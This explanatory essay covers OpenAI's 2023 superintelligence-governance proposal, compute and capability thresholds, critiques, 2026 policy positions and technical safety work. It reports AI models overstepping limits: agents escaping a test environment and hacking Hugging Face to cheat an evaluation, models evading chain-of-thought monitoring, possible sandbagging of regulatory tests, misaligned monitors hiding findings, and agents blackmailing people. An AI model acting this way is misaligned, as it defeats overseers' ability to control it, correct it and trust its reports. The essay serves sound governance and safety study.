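# Safety Before Superintelligence, and Exempting Less Capable AI from Strict Rules

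## The two claims and the terms they use

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Two claims about governing AI often appear together: that humanity needs a technical means of making a superintelligence safe, and that AI below some significant level of capability should be exempt from the strict rules a superintelligence would require. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short statement by three of the company's leaders, contains both.

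The line between the two groups of systems links the claims, and its placement matters more as the rule for superintelligence gets stricter. If a developer whose system crosses the line only has to fill in a form, a badly placed line does little harm. A firm spends an afternoon on unnecessary paperwork, or a regulator hears about a model some months late. But when crossing the line leads to a licence requirement, an outside audit or a ban, the same mistake can close a harmless project or leave a dangerous one unsupervised.

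### Systems and safety

OpenAI described superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. Neither definition includes a test for whether a system qualifies. Breadth of ability matters as much as strength, so a program that beats every human only at chess is not a superintelligence. Laws and bills need more precise definitions, and the ones they use differ.

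Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. An aligned system could still help a user who intends harm, so safety requires more than alignment. The technical means in the first claim has two parts. The first is a set of methods, including alignment, that let people build and run a superintelligence safely. The second is a way to show that these methods work, so that a regulator doesn't have to rely only on the developer's word.

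A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The British government's 2023 definition, quoted in the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard met this definition in 2023, but a model with only the same capabilities would not meet it in 2026, because the most advanced models had improved by then.

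An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. After release, the developer can't in practice call back the copies or watch how people use them, and anyone with enough chips can train the model further. For these reasons, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open models may warrant a lower threshold for some requirements.

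In a May 2023 statement, OpenAI's leaders said it was conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill level in most domains within ten years. That level is one rough measure of how close systems were to superintelligence in autumn 2026, when about a third of the ten years had passed. Superintelligence is a higher bar, because it would have to outperform people by a wide margin at nearly everything. The leaders also judged the risks of "today's systems" to be comparable to those of other internet technologies. That assessment covered the models of early 2023 and does not apply to the much more capable models of 2026.

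### Training compute and what it costs

The European Union's AI Act and a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, both set thresholds for training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the main American threshold was 10^26, ten times as high.

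Chips are rated in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

Regulators care about this quantity because it loosely tracks what a model can do. As developers add compute, along with data and parameters, a model's average prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Particular skills appear less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. This argument is of limited help to regulators, because in many tasks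 an almost correct answer is useless.

There is also no agreed way to count training compute, so the same model can have two different totals. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns from a very large body of data. The total under the AI Act also includes later steps such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

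In 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calculated how much it costs to reach a FLOP threshold using Nvidia's H100 chip in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. The same arithmetic still works with newer prices.

1. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak, when it works with numbers stored in only eight bits.
2. Real training runs waste much of that. Clark assumes 40% efficiency, which leaves 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s.
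3. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so one chip does 2.88 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.
4. Dividing 10^25 by that figure gives 3.47 million chip-hours. For 10^26 the answer is 34.7 million.

A developer with 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 14.5 days and 10^26 in about 145 days. With 100,000 H100s, it would reach 10^26 in about 14.5 days, if the chips ran as efficiently at that scale.

The price per chip-hour is the least certain input. Clark assumed $2, with a discount for bulk. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks cloud companies' posted prices, lists a median of $3.26 for reserved H100s in November 2026. Customers often pay less than posted prices. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October, EconoTimes reported in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the expensive end, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared*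 (2025, updated October 2026) lists $5.97 for chips reserved in advance from Amazon's cloud division.

| Basis of the price | Per H100-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP plus half for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 2024 assumption | $2.00 | $6.9 million | $69 million | $104 million |
| EconoTimes, completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $9.5 million | $95 million | $143 million |
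| Sarı, reserved median, November 2026 | $3.26 | $11.3 million | $113 million | $170 million |
| IntuitionLabs, Amazon reservations, October 2026 | $5.97 | $20.7 million | $207 million | $311 million |

The last column adds 50% for bugs, cluster faults and general mishaps, as Clark does. Adding the same 50% raises the cost of 10^25 FLOP at the November median to about $17 million. All of these figures cover only chip rental, not salaries, data or earlier experiments.

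Comparing $2 with $3.26 overstates the rise in prices, because Clark assumed a bulk rate and Sarı's index leaves out privately negotiated contracts, which anyone renting 35 million chip-hours would negotiate. Some of the rise is real, though. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which launched an index of one-year H100 contracts in 2026, reported that rental prices had gone up by 40%.

A newer chip won't necessarily make the run cheaper. The median on-demand price in November 2026 was $7.99 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $3.92 for the H100, so a B200 saves money only if it does more than about twice as much training work per hour. A chip with a lower hourly price can also cost more overall. By Clark's figures, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $119 million on older A100s at $0.80 an hour, because it would need about 150 million chip-hours, compared with $69 million on H100s.

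### Three ways to draw the line

A capability threshold depends on what a system can do. In many countries, an electric bicycle whose motor keeps pushing above a set speed counts as a moped and needs a number plate. For AI, the test could be whether a model can, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Of the three kinds of threshold, this one is most closely tied to the danger, and OpenAI's exemption uses it.

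A model's capabilities are hard to test reliably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes two main methods: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to score a model, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weak points. Benchmark scores can shift with small changes in wording or when test questions have leaked into the training data. Red-teaming goes deeper but costs more, and two teams may reach different verdicts on the same model. It is much harder to show that a model lacks a skill than to show that it has one. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger regulation. Reliable results come only after training, when the developer has already spent the money.

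A compute threshold uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. Many countries similarly restrict learner motorcyclists to small engines, because officials can check engine size from the papers before anyone rides, and bigger engines tend to make faster motorcycles. Developers plan their compute before a training run begins, so they know in advance whether a rule will apply. Afterwards, an inspector can check the total against the chip-hours on a cloud provider's bills. However, training compute is only loosely linked to capability. Fine-tuning, better prompts and other additions after pre-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and in some cases more than a twentyfold increase would, at a small fraction of the cost.

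A developer threshold applies strict rules only to companies above a certain size, usually measured by revenue or research spending. Value-added tax often works this way, with a shop having to register only once its yearly turnover passes a set sum. Accounts are easy to check, and the companies above the line can afford lawyers and safety staff. But a company's size doesn't determine how dangerous a particular model is, since a small laboratory can build a dangerous one and a very large company builds many that are harmless.

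Lawmakers can combine a compute threshold with a cost threshold. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained on more than 10^26 operations if that compute also cost more than $100 million. Whether a model meets the cost condition depends on the market price of compute. On Clark's assumptions, a clean run just past 10^26 operations would have cost $69 million, so the bill would not have applied. At the median reserved price of November 2026, the same run would cost $113 million and be covered.

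### Two kinds of error

Any such line can fail by missing a dangerous system or by burdening a harmless one.

MegaSyn was a tool for designing drug molecules. Researchers had it search for the most toxic compounds instead of the least toxic, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites it as an example of risk from smaller, specialised models, which a threshold set for large general-purpose models would miss.

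Lowering the threshold covers such models, but also many others. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the article appeared, and according to the article, the smaller general-purpose ones had not yet posed extreme risks. A general threshold of 10^23 would have put their developers through the same procedure as the makers of the largest systems, and regulators would have had to read all the paperwork. To avoid this, the 2023 executive order kept 10^26 for general models and applied 10^23 only to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That reduces the problem, but someone then has to verify what data a developer used.

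To illustrate the trade-off, suppose there are six models. Three are harmless, at 5 × 10^23, 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The other three are dangerous: a specialised biology model at 2 × 10^23 FLOP and two general models at 5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Line | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models burdened |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 0 | 3 |

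No position of the line eliminates both misses and needless burdens, because the models' order by compute differs from their order by danger. A lower line covers every model that the higher one covered, and perhaps more, so it can reduce misses but not needless burdens. A higher line does the reverse. Some moves reduce one error without increasing the other. For example, lowering the line from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP catches the dangerous model at 5 × 10^25 and burdens no harmless one. Catching the biology model as well requires a line below 2 × 10^23, which burdens all three harmless models. To reduce both errors at once, a regulator needs a measure that better separates dangerous models from harmless ones. How well existing measures do this is an empirical question.

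Where the line should go then depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the chance that a given model is dangerous, M the harm from missing a dangerous model, and B the harm from burdening a harmless one. If the rule prevents the harm from dangerous models, it should cover a model when p × M > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (M + B). If missing a dangerous model does a thousand times as much harm as burdening a harmless one, the rule should cover any model with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If the rule were ten times as burdensome and M stayed the same, that threshold would rise to about 1%. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could kill everyone will set M so high that almost any chance of danger justifies covering the model. Someone who doubts this and thinks a ban would end useful research will want a much higher threshold, even if both accept all the same measurements.

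Making the first step less burdensome can soften the trade-off. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* favours compute as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold triggers closer scrutiny, such as capability tests, and heavier duties can wait for the results. B is then small at the first stage, so the threshold can be lower. However, a model that stays below the threshold, as a small biology model might, still isn't tested.

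## OpenAI's 2023 proposal for governing superintelligence

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief executive, president and chief scientist, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023. Days earlier, Altman had appeared before a US Senate subcommittee. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider licences or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". *Governance of superintelligence* proposed international oversight and added an exemption for weaker systems.

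### What the leaders proposed

OpenAI's leaders first proposed coordination among the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. An inspector would need a scale for measuring that growth to tell whether a developer had broken the agreement, but the leaders didn't suggest one.

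The new organisation would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It would oversee any effort above a threshold of "capability (or resources like compute)". It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deploy their systems. The leaders expected companies to adopt some of its requirements voluntarily first, and individual countries to then write them into law. They wanted the organisation to deal with existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to national governments.

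The comparison with the IAEA is loose. The IAEA inspects and reports, but national regulators license reactors and shut them down. OpenAI's leaders wanted an authority that could itself limit deployment, which would require governments to give up more control than they did over nuclear power. Nuclear inspectors also have a physical material to account for, and the leaders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would serve a similar purpose.

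In two sentences, OpenAI's leaders wrote that humanity needs the technical capability to make a superintelligence safe, and that this is an open research question on which OpenAI and others were working hard. In July 2023, the company formed its Superalignment team to work on this. The leaders didn't explain what would count as success or who would judge it.

Under the heading "What's not in scope", OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies and open-source projects be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without the kind of regulation they wanted for more capable systems. They named only licences and audits as burdens, but the exemption also covers the inspections, compliance tests and deployment limits they had just described. They argued that society's usual approaches seemed adequate for the risks of the systems of the time, and that applying similar standards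 to much weaker technology would dilute the focus on the dangerous systems. They didn't say which laws they had in mind for the weaker systems.

The leaders did not propose stopping development. They argued that superintelligence could bring enormous benefits, and that because building it costs less each year and more groups are trying, stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. They wrote that humanity needs the technical means to make superintelligence safe, but they did not write that development must stop until those means exist.

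### Why the means might have to come first

The leaders did not set out a formal argument. Reconstructed as premises and a conclusion, the case for safety first is:

1. A superintelligence could cause harm that nobody could reverse.
2. Nobody yet has a method that would reliably prevent this.
3. Nobody could make such a system safe after it had started to cause that harm.
4. Therefore, people must have the means of making a superintelligence safe before they build one.

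To argue that superintelligence could cause irreversible harm, OpenAI's leaders cited its expected power and compared it to nuclear energy and synthetic biology. They predicted that AI systems might do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That makes large harm conceivable, but it doesn't explain why such a system would do harm or why people couldn't correct it.

Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, gives part of the missing explanation in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He argues that the main difficulty is generalisation, because a system may fail to apply the values it learned in training to situations unlike any it has seen. He expects some AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) to pursue their own objectives and to trick or blackmail people into helping them.

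There is some evidence that agents can overstep their limits. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. People could still investigate and tighten the controls afterwards, so the incident is much stronger evidence that a system can escape its bounds than that the harm would be permanent.

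How much delay is justified depends on how likely permanent harm is, which OpenAI's leaders did not estimate. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His estimate is a personal judgement that no experiment can check.

The leaders effectively conceded that no reliable method existed when they called the matter an open research question. Three years later, Pachocki describes two main ways of training a model to behave well, each with a known weakness:

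- Developers can reward good behaviour while the model learns to complete tasks. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people and broke other limits.
- Developers can build on the good behaviour a model picks up from its early training data. If they then train it hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to bend its own reasoning to reach them.

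Developers therefore need to check whether the training worked. OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. It tries not to train on that text directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable because models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything out. He also reports progress, and considers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model when he wrote, significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. His account is good evidence that the problem was still open in September 2026, though not that it can't be solved.

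The 2023 text gives the least support to the premise that safety can't come later. The leaders wrote only that, given the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive". In his Senate testimony, Altman had called learning from real-world use "vital for creating safer AI systems", because a developer can't foresee every misuse or failure. OpenAI released models gradually, watched how people used them and improved the safeguards.

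The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of harm. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer can withdraw or retrain it. If a system can prevent people from correcting it, they may not get a second attempt. The premise therefore holds only for systems that can prevent correction, and the leaders didn't say how to recognise such systems in advance.

Pachocki writes that advances in safety have been closely tied to advances in capability. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only after researchers built models that reason at length. If that pattern continues, a developer can't finish the safety work before building the capable system, because some of the methods will emerge only during development. He proposes building up safety cases step by step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough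 for a given use.

This supports the weaker conclusion that each increase in capability should wait for a convincing safety case. The approach works only if failures at one step are small enough to survive and developers can learn from them about the next step. Pachocki himself warns that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders did not say whether the means to make superintelligence safe had to exist before training, before release or before some level of ability. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) tied the condition to release, saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". But a condition that applies only at release can come too late, because the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing.

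Someone could accept the whole argument without favouring a ban, since developers could instead slow down or move researchers from capability to safety. Supporting a ban also requires believing that governments could enforce it without creating worse dangers, which OpenAI's leaders doubted.

### Why weaker systems might be exempt

The case for the exemption needs one premise that the leaders left unstated, the fourth below:

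1. Society's usual approaches can manage the risks of systems below the threshold.
2. Licences and audits would hold back useful work on those systems.
3. Strict rules for weak systems would distract regulators from the dangerous ones.
4. Regulators can tell which systems are below the threshold.
5. Therefore, systems below the threshold should be free of these rules.

The leaders assessed the risks of the systems that existed in May 2023, but they exempted every system below the threshold. GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, was far short of superintelligence, and they offered no argument about the many possible systems in between. Their worry about diluted focus concerned technology "far below this bar", so it doesn't apply to a system just below the bar, which could be almost as dangerous as one just above it.

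A system can also be dangerous without being superintelligent. Pachocki writes that AI can become very useful or very dangerous once it exceeds enough human abilities, even if it doesn't exceed all of them. A model that breaks into computers better than any person but runs a business badly might stay below a threshold for general capability. Regulators would need separate thresholds for particular dangerous skills to catch it.

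The claim about burdens is plausible, at least for small firms. In a 2025 letter to California's governor, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI wrote about compliance costs: "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". The claim about distraction is also plausible if an agency has few experts. An agency with 40 inspectors could assign eight to each of five leading developers. If it also had to cover a thousand small ones, each inspector would have to watch about 25 developers. But a government could hire more inspectors or check smaller developers less strictly, and OpenAI's leaders didn't discuss either option.

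The unstated premise is the hardest to assess, because OpenAI's leaders gave no number for the threshold. The Decoder noted at the time that they had not defined "superintelligence" either. They wrote that the international authority's threshold could be based on capability or compute, but they described the exemption only in terms of capability. Compute tracks capability only loosely, so the two lines could cover different models.

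### The charge of protecting incumbents

In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, Joanna Bryson (2023), who studies AI governance, argued that both halves of the proposal served OpenAI. In her view, the company could accept heavy rules because, as the market leader, it would be hurt less than its rivals, while the exemption would free its existing products from audits and from checks on whether it followed good practice. Bryson was right that OpenAI's leaders named no rules for those products, but they had asked to exempt them only from the kind of regulation they proposed for superintelligence, not from all product law.

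In Jabberwocking's *Should AI be regulated?*, the blogger Kevin Drum wrote that the exemption would leave everything OpenAI was selling unregulated, and that the strict rules would apply only to systems he placed almost twenty years away. The strength of this argument depends on how soon such systems arrive. In February 2026, Altman said that early versions of true superintelligence could be only a couple of years away, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. If Altman is right, the strict rules would begin to matter far sooner than Drum expected.

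The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticized licensing more broadly in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that it would concentrate the industry in a few companies and could make AI less safe. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. They also saw the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

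An opinion article in The Wall Street Journal went further and claimed that the true purpose of AI regulation was to suppress open-source work and deter startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz republished it. Venture capital firms profit when startups succeed, so they too have a commercial interest in this debate.

Supporters of the exemption reply that it protects the developers the critics worry about. GeekWire reported that, at the Senate hearing, Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. A student who adapts a small open model would not need a licence or have to pay for an audit.

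That answers the objection for developers who stay well below the threshold, but it works less well for a challenger about to cross it. Suppose that licences, audits and extra security cost $50 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, while a rival with $100 million would spend 50%, just as its models became good enough to compete.

Falling costs would bring more developers to that point. Kapoor and Narayanan note that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At the same rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, could be trained for less than $1 million. Its training used 384 A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the hourly prices they list,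 $1.44 to $4.10, that costs between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate holds only at prices near the bottom of the range.

Falling costs create a problem for any exemption based on capability. If regulators keep the threshold fixed, more small developers will reach it and lose the exemption. If regulators raise it as the frontier advances, small developers will stay exempt, but systems with abilities that once justified strict rules will become exempt too. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most. OpenAI's leaders had cited falling costs to argue that a ban would be hard to enforce, but these also make it harder for their proposed international authority to enforce its rules.

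None of this settles whether the rules would reduce the danger, since a rule can help OpenAI and still be needed. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, made this point to Quiroz-Gutierrez in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California for stricter rules. He thought the changes could create a "moat" around established companies but might still be needed as models become more advanced.

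### What OpenAI's leaders hold in 2026

Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024 and endorsed Pachocki as his successor. OpenAI's lobbying also changed. It opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to protect it from state AI bills, according to Fortune (2025). In 2023 Altman had suggested licences for both development and release. In June 2026 he urged lawmakers to reject mandatory government approval of models before release and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026).

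Some of the 2023 proposal survived these changes. Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world urgently needed AI regulation and that a body like the IAEA could coordinate it, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026).

Pachocki's essay of 6 September 2026 expresses more alarm than the 2023 post. He expects that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He therefore hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards. He thinks those standards should then become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

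He does not call for a general halt. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need capable, aligned AI to protect computer systems from hostile AI. He also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he doesn't think greatly accelerating such research is the right collective choice. This is a strong reason for common rules, because a company that slows down alone loses its position unless a rule makes every leading developer slow down too.

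Three days later, the company asked for such rules in the United States. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national regulation based on capability. He wants common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. He also wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. He writes that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely".

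That sentence makes safety a condition of development, which the 2023 post did not do. But it applies only to AI that improves itself without people, not to every route to superintelligence. Altman drew a similar limit a few days later. As Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping.

The exemption has changed much less. Lehane would apply the requirements to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and leave out startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He now justifies this by arguing that obligations should match capabilities and risks, and that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. He no longer compares the risks with those of other internet technologies.

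He also predicts that open models will approach today's frontier and become widely available. If the threshold rises as the best models improve, developers will eventually be able to release a model as capable as Astra without meeting the frontier requirements. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Astra had already reached the level at which OpenAI thought a model might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Lehane's description combines two tests, a laboratory's resources and its models' capabilities, and he doesn't say which should determine whether the requirements apply to a small laboratory with a frontier model.

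Some critics doubt OpenAI's support for strict rules because of its record. In November 2026, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned that support given the company's earlier opposition to regulation, as Jolyen reported in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*. Lehane acknowledges part of this change in position, writing that OpenAI reconsidered some California bills after the recent jump in capabilities.

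Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. In early December, the Associated Press still described federal limits on AI as a task for the Congress that takes office in 2027. The accord that Altman and other company heads had signed with President Trump in September was voluntary.

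## The attempt to build the technical means

Making a superintelligence safe would require technical means for at least five tasks: giving the system the goals its developers intend, judging work that people can't check, seeing what the system is doing and why, keeping it correctable, and showing that all this holds for systems stronger than any people have tested.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to work on these tasks. The plan covers AI that matches or beats the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical work. It leaves new risks from superintelligence to future research, so part of the problem would remain even if the plan fully succeeded.

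### The tasks and their main methods

Developers shape a model's goals largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Shah and colleagues propose robust training to widen the range of situations this training covers. Automated tools search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers add those inputs to the training data.

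Human feedback stops being reliable when people can't tell good work from bad. Someone grading the moves of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, would have this problem. Scalable oversight uses AI to help the human judge. In one version, called debate, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a person. Debate relies on people being able to recognise a flaw once a model points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves.

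Developers can see some of what a system is doing by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests, as thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Interpretability researchers try to understand the calculations inside the model, which could reveal a system that only pretends to be aligned. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues judged this research "still quite nascent" and said it could not yet do that.

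A correctable system lets people stop it, retrain it or change its instructions. Developers can train a model to ask before it does anything important and irreversible, and to pause when a user reacts badly. Because that training may fail, Shah and colleagues add a second line of defence, often called AI control, which treats the model like an employee who may be disloyal. The developer limits what the model can reach and records what it does. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one. If the monitors are AI models too, they could also be misaligned and withhold what they find.

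### Safety cases

The fifth task is to show that the methods work, usually with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides the definition of a safety case into an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. Engineers have used safety cases for cars that rely on machine learning, for healthcare and for high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

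A passenger lift illustrates the four parts. The evidence might be tests of the cable and the emergency brake. The argument is the reason those tests are enough, and the scope is the maximum load and the kind of building. The objective is that passengers are safe enough, not just that the lift meets a technical standard. Likewise, a developer who ran every recommended test on an AI model would still have to explain why the results mean the model is safe.

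Shah and colleagues describe four arguments that a developer could use to show that a model won't cause severe harm through misalignment.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried | It fails once the system is capable enough |
| Control | People would notice harmful actions and stop them | Monitors may miss the actions or help to hide them |
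| Incentives | Training rewarded the intended goal, so the system pursues it | Training can't cover every situation |
| Understanding | Analysis of the model's internals shows that its outputs are safe | Interpretability is far from supporting this |

They thought the inability argument was appropriate for the models of early 2025 but warned that it might soon stop applying. It could not apply to a superintelligence, which would be able to cause severe harm if it tried. A safety case for a superintelligence would therefore need some combination of the other three arguments, each of which still depends on unsolved research problems.

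### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, six weeks after its leaders' post on governance. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years, and promised the effort 20% of the compute OpenAI had already secured. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. OpenAI admitted that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence because they relied on human supervision.

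The team didn't intend to do all the research itself. It wanted to build an AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align stronger systems step by step. It first needed a way to trust that AI researcher, and the plan for this had three parts:

1. Develop a training method that works on tasks people find hard to evaluate, using scalable oversight and a better understanding of how models generalise.
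2. Check the resulting model by automatically searching its behaviour and its internals for problems.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

The announcement also defined success as a solution backed by evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. At the time, Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* urged scepticism, arguing that a focus on hypothetical risks drew regulators' attention away from immediate ones such as misinformation.

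The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left the company, and Leike resigned days later. OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips.

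The promise was vague, which made it hard to check. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Several sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Leike confirmed part of the account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but the claim about the 20% comes from the anonymous sources.

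The team's closure is evidence more about OpenAI's priorities than about how hard the problem is. The team closed with more than three years left on its schedule and, if the sources are right, without the resources the schedule assumed.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on supervising something smarter than oneself. No superhuman general-purpose model existed to study, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. For each task they did the following:

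1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct answers − small model)

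Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large one scores 90% after training on correct answers. If the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points between them, so the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means that it did as well as it did when trained on correct answers.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. The results varied widely across the three kinds of task.

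| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of the most successful method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About 50% when a model at GPT-2's level supervised GPT-4 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps between the models | Large improvement for the biggest models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points higher |

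On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues rewarded the large model for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. In chess they used a chain of models, each used to train a slightly larger one. This chain resembles the plan of using each generation of AI to align the next, but it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. Extra training on the text of the conversations, before the model saw any labels, did improve its predictions of preferences.

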